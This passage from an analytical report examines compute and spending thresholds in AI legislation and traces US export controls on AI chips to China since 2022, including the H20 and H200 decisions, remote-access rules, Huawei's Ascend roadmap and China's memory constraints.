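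A law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover 14–16 new models a year between 2025 and 2028, while the number above a fixed threshold would keep growing. If hardware stopped improving, the threshold would rise only with spending on training, and if hardware improved faster, the threshold would rise faster. Either way, the rule would cover the largest models, and roughly the same number of them.

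Because of the access effect, a threshold tied to the largest training run could exempt increasingly capable models. If the largest run grew from 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, a new model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ would be exempt, although last year's threshold would have covered it and better algorithms had since made such models more capable. One company could exempt its rivals by training a single very large model. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies mostly keep secret. The 1990s proposal to tie export limits to the list of the 500 fastest computers avoided this last problem because the list was public.

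A spending test works like a compute threshold indexed to price-performance, since $100 million buys 10²⁶ FLOP today and will buy four times as much in 2030 if price-performance doubles every two years. Several US proposals have used one. For example, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

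Spending is also a better measure of a developer's size than revenue. A company with billions from investors and no revenue could train the world's largest model and avoid most duties in California and New York. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the FRONTIER Act, calls this the "Ilya loophole" and credits the bill with closing it by counting development spending and dropping the revenue floor for the lowest tier. But the higher tiers in the July text still require revenue as well as spending, including $50 million in revenue for the middle tier, so a company with no sales would stay in the lowest tier.

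Spending depends on prices, though, and some developers pay less than others. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar that Google spends on its own chips buys about 2.6 times as much computing as a dollar spent on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra. Under a $100 million test, Google could therefore train a much larger model than a competitor before the law applied. Inflation also lowers the real value of the threshold, and companies can argue about which staff, experiments and failed runs to include. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent some of these arguments by counting spending regardless of how a company records it in its accounts.

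These errors matter less where the duties are light. In the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act, a developer mainly has to publish a report on each model and report serious incidents, so a compute threshold that is too low does little harm by covering some harmless models. In the top tier, which the same commentary expects to include about five companies, developers must pay a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously. That tier depends mainly on spending and revenue, which remain usable measures of a developer's size whether hardware progress stalls or speeds up.

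## US export controls on AI chips since 2022

The US also restricts exports of the chips used to train AI models, mainly to keep them from China. A fixed limit on the performance of exported chips leaves the affected buyers further behind every year, provided that the best chips sold elsewhere keep improving and those buyers have no other supplier. A compute threshold instead covers more developers as chips improve.

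### Total processing performance and performance density

The export rules calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP) from its multiply-accumulates, operations in which it multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The current definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

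TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

performance density = TPP / chip area in mm²

The formula includes a factor of 2 because data sheets count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. If a chip supports several number formats, the exporter has to use the one that gives the highest TPP. The area includes only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors such as FinFETs.

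Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. This figure counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The rules exclude these, which leaves about 990 trillion FLOP/s, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. The chip's area is 814 mm².

- TPP = 2 × 495 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- Performance density = 15,800 / 814 ≈ 19.4

The 8-bit speed is twice as high and the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is the same.

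### The limits of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department's export control agency, began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China and said it would normally refuse them. It argued that China used such chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. The requirement applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 on an earlier version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip since 2020, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

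A chip had to reach both limits to need a licence. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with the same peak speed but slower links. Slow links matter most when thousands of chips train one model together, but developers can partly compensate in software. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that it had learned of other chips with nearly the same value for training. It dropped the link limit and added performance density, because otherwise a buyer could just order a larger number of smaller chips. For data-centre chips, the new limits were:

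| TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 25 days' notice |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | 25 days' notice |

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it needed neither a licence nor notice.

The agency expected ordinary hardware to reach these limits as it improved. To keep the rule from covering more and more consumer products, it exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. But Nvidia's fastest gaming card of 2022, which cost $1,599, already had a TPP of about 5,300. As with the workstations of the early 1990s, a limit meant for specialised machines covered a consumer product within a year.

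### When memory became the limit

The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory. A language model produces text in pieces called tokens, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. For a single user, the highest possible speed is therefore:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the model

A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, which a chip must read from memory to generate each token. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most 48 tokens per second for one user. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second and can produce at most 57. The H20 could therefore be about 20% faster on this task, although its TPP was only 15% as high. Chips can serve many users with each pass through memory, and arithmetic speed matters more then, so the H100 was still the better chip overall and far better for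 training.

When the agency wrote the first rules, training was the main concern, and TPP describes training speed fairly well. Developers have since relied more on agents and on models that reason at length before answering, both of which produce many more tokens. TPP became less useful because of this change in how chips are used, rather than because hardware improved faster than expected.

The agency has added memory to the rules in stages. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of DRAM that sit next to the processor in AI chips. Any stack that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per mm² needs a licence for China. An HBM3 stack, the type in the H100, delivers about 7. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and any other chip with the same memory or link bandwidth.

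### Country quotas, the H20 and the H200

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to almost the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also placed controls on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Close allies could buy chips freely, and most other countries had quotas, generally 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) each for 2025 to 2027. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, a single buyer could also get up to 26.9 million TPP a year under an exemption for small orders.

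A quota in TPP covers fewer chips as chips get more powerful. The 790 million TPP quota would have covered 50,000 H100s or 20,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (TPP 40,000). Based on Epoch AI's prices, that much computing power cost about $1.3 billion in early 2023 and $560 million in late 2025. Once a country had used its whole quota, its computing power would have stayed the same while the leading countries' grew about 2.5-fold a year.

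The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from the industry and allied governments. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The quotas therefore never had a measurable effect.

According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In between, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on unsold stock. In August the company agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales, but by then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

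In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, an H100 with faster memory. The conditions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January:

- The agency reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
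- Sales to China can't exceed half of the computing power that US customers have received in the same product.
- The exports must not delay orders from US customers or use factory capacity that those customers need.
- An independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment.

The H200 has a TPP of 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so the agency evidently set the limits just above two existing products. The White House did something similar in August 2000, when it set the computer export limit slightly above the performance of machines that manufacturers planned to sell within months.

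Few H200s reached China at first. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control agency, pressed his staff to speed up approvals. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Chinese government was also holding the chips back. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that it let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

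### The position in December 2026

Nvidia no longer sells data-centre chips to China, although it has US approval. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in its third quarter and left such sales out of its forecast. At $25,000–30,000 per chip, that was 80,000–96,000 H200s.

The newest rule deals with chips that never enter China. Older rules mostly covered only chip exports, and a Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in another country. Officials in the US, Singapore and Malaysia are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, or the chips in its supply chain. They suspect that some of Nvidia's chips went on to China, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from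 indirect access to American AI*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

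"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The total can include chips in several data centres if they work as one. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, about 300 Blackwell chips, or probably 60–86 of Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, which is about one rack. Running at a third of their peak speed for 100 days, the H100s could perform roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than DeepSeek used for V3.

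At Epoch AI's late-2025 prices, 12 million TPP costs $8.6 million. If price-performance doubles every two years, it will cost about $2 million in late 2029, so smaller and smaller data centres will need licences. Whether this is a fault depends on the aim of the controls. If it is dangerous for China to have 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it will be just as dangerous when that computing costs less, but the agency will have to check far more customers.

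Congress may expand these controls. The House has passed a bill that would extend them to remote access, and senators have proposed tracking exported chips, compelling allies to match US limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers, and letting Congress review licences for AI chips.

Only one of the current limits rises on a schedule. Chip factories have to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for example that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), this limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. That is about 7% a year, while transistor density in Apple's phone chips grows 17% a year. At that pace, a chip of constant size with 30 billion transistors in 2025 would have about 56 billion in 2029, so even this limit becomes stricter over time.

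### Does a fixed limit become stricter?

Before 2022, US policy was to keep China a couple of generations behind. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called this a "sliding scale" and said that the US now had to keep "as large a lead as possible". A limit that stays put while the best chips improve produces a growing lead without any further decision:

ratio = initial ratio × 2^(t/d)

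The ratio compares the best chip on the market with the best one China can buy, t is the number of years since the government set the limit, and d is the number of years the best chip's speed takes to double.

In early 2024 the best chip was the H100 and the permitted one was the H20, so the initial ratio was 15,800 / 2,368 ≈ 6.7. The table shows what happens if the limit stays the same:

| Progress of the best chip | d (years) | After 3 years | After 6 years |
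|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's TPP, H100 to Rubin | 1.1 | 44 | 290 |
| 16-bit speed (Epoch AI's trend) | 2.3 | 17 | 41 |
| As slow as transistor density | 4.4 | 11 | 17 |
| No progress | – | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The pace of hardware progress matters far more for export controls than for AI timelines, because developers can make up for slow progress by buying more chips more easily than buyers can get around a limit on chip quality by spending more. If progress stopped, the limit would still keep China's imported chips 6.7 times slower, but the gap would no longer grow.

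The first row includes Nvidia's 4-bit arithmetic, so the result depends on which speed is used. Rubin's TPP is 200,000 at the peak speed Nvidia advertises for running models (50 PFLOPS) and 140,000 at the speed it gives for training (35 PFLOPS).

What actually happened to the ratio had as much to do with policy as with hardware:

| | Best Nvidia chip for China | Best Nvidia chip | Ratio of TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
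| Spring 2023 | H800 | H100 | 1 |
| Early 2024 | H20 | H100 | 6.7 |
| Late 2025 | H20 | Blackwell Ultra | 25 |
| Early 2026 | H200 | Blackwell Ultra | 3.8 |
| Autumn 2026 | H200 | Rubin | 9–13 |

Two years of hardware progress raised the ratio between the performance of the best US chip and that of the best chip allowed for export to China almost fourfold. The decision to allow H200 sales to China then cut the ratio by a factor of 6.7, and Rubin raised it again within eight months. The H200 policy keeps China a generation or two behind only if the government updates the limit with each new chip. Forecasters therefore have to predict these decisions as well as the hardware.

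Rubin's lead also depends on the measure. It reads 19,200 gigabytes per second from memory, 4.8 times as much as the H20 and 4 times as much as the H200. Its TPP, the rules' main measure, is 59–84 times the H20's. The gap for running models is therefore probably much smaller than the gap in TPP.

### Huawei's roadmap

The formula assumes that China has to import its AI chips, but it also makes its own. The most important are Huawei's Ascend chips. In September 2025 the company published a roadmap for them, something it had avoided while it was trying not to attract attention:

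| Chip | Planned date | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | on sale in 2025 | about 12,800 | 3.2 |
| 950PR | early 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| 950DT | late 2026 | 8,000 | 4.0 |
| 960 | late 2027 | 16,000 | 9.6 |
| 970 | late 2028 | 32,000 | 14.4 |

Huawei's 950 chips have a lower TPP than its 910C, partly because the 910C combines two large pieces of silicon. Even the 970, in late 2028, would have a lower TPP than Nvidia's Blackwell had four years earlier, and less memory bandwidth than Nvidia's Rubin has now.

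From 2026 to 2028 Huawei plans to double TPP every year, much faster than it has managed before. The first Ascend 910, in 2019, had a 16-bit speed of 0.26 PFLOPS, and the 910C reached about 0.8 six years later, a doubling every 3.7 years. If Huawei does double TPP every year and keeps doing so after 2028, the time it needs to catch up is:

years = log₂(ratio) / (1/c − 1/d)

Here c is Huawei's doubling time and d is Nvidia's. Nvidia's Rubin has a TPP of 140,000, which is 17.5 times Huawei's 8,000. With its TPP doubling every year, Huawei would catch up in about 45 years if Nvidia's TPP keeps doubling every 1.1 years, in 7 years if Nvidia slowed to doubling every 2.3 years, and in 4 years if Nvidia stopped improving. At its past pace, Huawei would fall further behind in the first two cases and take about 15 years to catch up in the third.

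These are comparisons of single chips, and Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 910C chips, while an Nvidia rack has 72. This uses more electricity, which is less of a problem in China than in the US, but it also needs many more chips.

### How many chips China can make

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, put the figure at about 800,000, including older models. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Some of the difference arises because a 910C contains two pieces of silicon (dies), so the same output can be reported as 600,000 chips or 1.2 million dies. Kessler also had a reason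 to give a low figure, since he was defending the controls.

Even the highest estimate is small compared with world sales. If all 800,000 chips had been 910Cs, they would have equalled about 650,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that buyers worldwide acquired the equivalent of about 11 million H100s in the last nine months of 2025. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official who supports the controls, estimated that Huawei produced about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, and that this figure would fall to about 2% by 2027.

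Licensed imports can therefore matter a great deal. If Huawei kept to its 2026 plan, it made about 150,000 of its 910C chips per quarter, equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. The H200s that Nvidia sold in its third quarter would have added about 70–80% to that amount.

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes most of Huawei's processors without EUV machines. In August 2023 a Huawei phone went on sale with a 7 nm-class SMIC chip, which surprised many observers. TSMC had reached that generation five years earlier. In late 2025 the analysis company TechInsights found that a chip in another Huawei phone was made with an improved SMIC process, denser than the first but much less dense than the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung had started using in 2020.

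Yields are lower too. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's AI chips worked, up from 20% a year earlier. A wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so 1.2 million working dies would take 37,500 wafers at a yield of 40%, or 25,000 at 60%. Over a year, that is two to three thousand wafers a month, while estimates of SMIC's monthly capacity for its most advanced processes are in the tens of thousands. Phones and other chips need some of that capacity, but a shortage of wafers alone probably doesn't explain Huawei's low output.

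**Memory.** HBM is a more likely constraint. Each 910C needs eight stacks, and Huawei has relied on foreign stacks that Chinese buyers stockpiled before the December 2024 rule. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. It expected ChangXin Memory (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker, to produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips. If both estimates are right, Huawei can make 600,000 chips a year for a few years, but output would fall by more than half once the stockpile runs out, unless CXMT or Huawei's own HBM programme expands. The memory limit would then have had little visible effect in its first two years, even if it turns out to be the most effective of the controls.

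These estimates are from 2025, and China has strong reasons to hide its production. The lowest and highest estimates for a single past year differ by a factor of four, which is more than the error in most of the roadmap's 15-year forecasts. A forecast that depends on Chinese supply should allow for this uncertainty.

### Does the lead widen?

Supporters of the controls expect the gap to grow by itself. One comment on the 2022 rule, to which the agency replied in 2023, assumed that chips made outside China would keep outpacing those available to Chinese developers. The record since then fits that assumption. The TPP of Nvidia's best chip has risen about ninefold or more since the H100, while Huawei's next chips are slower than its last. Supporters can also point out that Chinese companies bought $2.4 billion worth of H200s, which were two generations old, and would probably not have done so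 if domestic chips had been good enough and plentiful.

Opponents say that controls create the competitor they are meant to prevent, because Chinese companies that would have bought from Nvidia now have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the revenue and experience to improve. The agency accepted in 2023 that the controls might give Chinese suppliers an opening, and said it had aimed them at items that China could not make. Huang has long argued against giving up the Chinese market. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes an April 2026 interview in which he called doing so a "disservice to our country". By August 2026, according to James, domestic chips dominated the Chinese market.

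The controls may not be the main cause of China's shift to domestic chips. The Chinese government discouraged purchases of the H20 and restricted imports of the H200 when the US was willing to sell both. It seems to want domestic chips whatever US policy is, so lifting the controls might not win back the market. But the controls of 2022 and 2023 probably added to China's urgency, and its response to later US offers can't show what it would have done without them.

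The cost to US companies is also disputed. Before the October 2023 rule, Nvidia said 20–25% of its data-centre revenue came from China and the other affected countries. Licensed sales in late 2026 were 2% of its total quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. A fifth of that revenue would be about $23 billion, but Nvidia could not have earned all of it, because the supply of memory and TSMC wafers limits how many chips it can deliver. While this shortage lasts, most chips that China doesn't buy go to other customers. If supply catches up with demand, Nvidia will lose revenue and have less money for research than it would otherwise have had.

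The hardware record gives some support to each side. Growth in transistor density at the leading edge has slowed, which helps China. SMIC has been about five years behind TSMC. When density doubled every two years, a five-year lag meant a 5.7-fold gap in density, but at the pace of Apple's phone chips it means only a 2.2-fold gap. Much of Nvidia's recent progress has also come from lower-precision arithmetic and better chip design, which Huawei can adopt without better factories. Huawei's 950-series chips already handle 4-bit numbers.

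Growth in memory bandwidth strengthens the case for the controls. Bandwidth grew 5.7-fold from Nvidia's H100 to Rubin in under four years, doubling every 1.5 years, because of new generations of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only three companies make these in volume, and China has to reproduce both the memory and the equipment for stacking it. If the next generations of HBM arrive on time and the Chinese memory maker CXMT stays several years behind, the controls will widen the gap in running models as well as in training them.

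Huawei's 960, due in late 2027 with twice the H200's memory bandwidth, is the clearest early test of the controls. If Huawei ships hundreds of thousands on time with Chinese-made memory, the case that controls only delay China will be much stronger. A delay of a year or two, or small volumes, would suggest that the memory limit is working. The release date alone will be weak evidence, since a company can announce a chip and sell very few.
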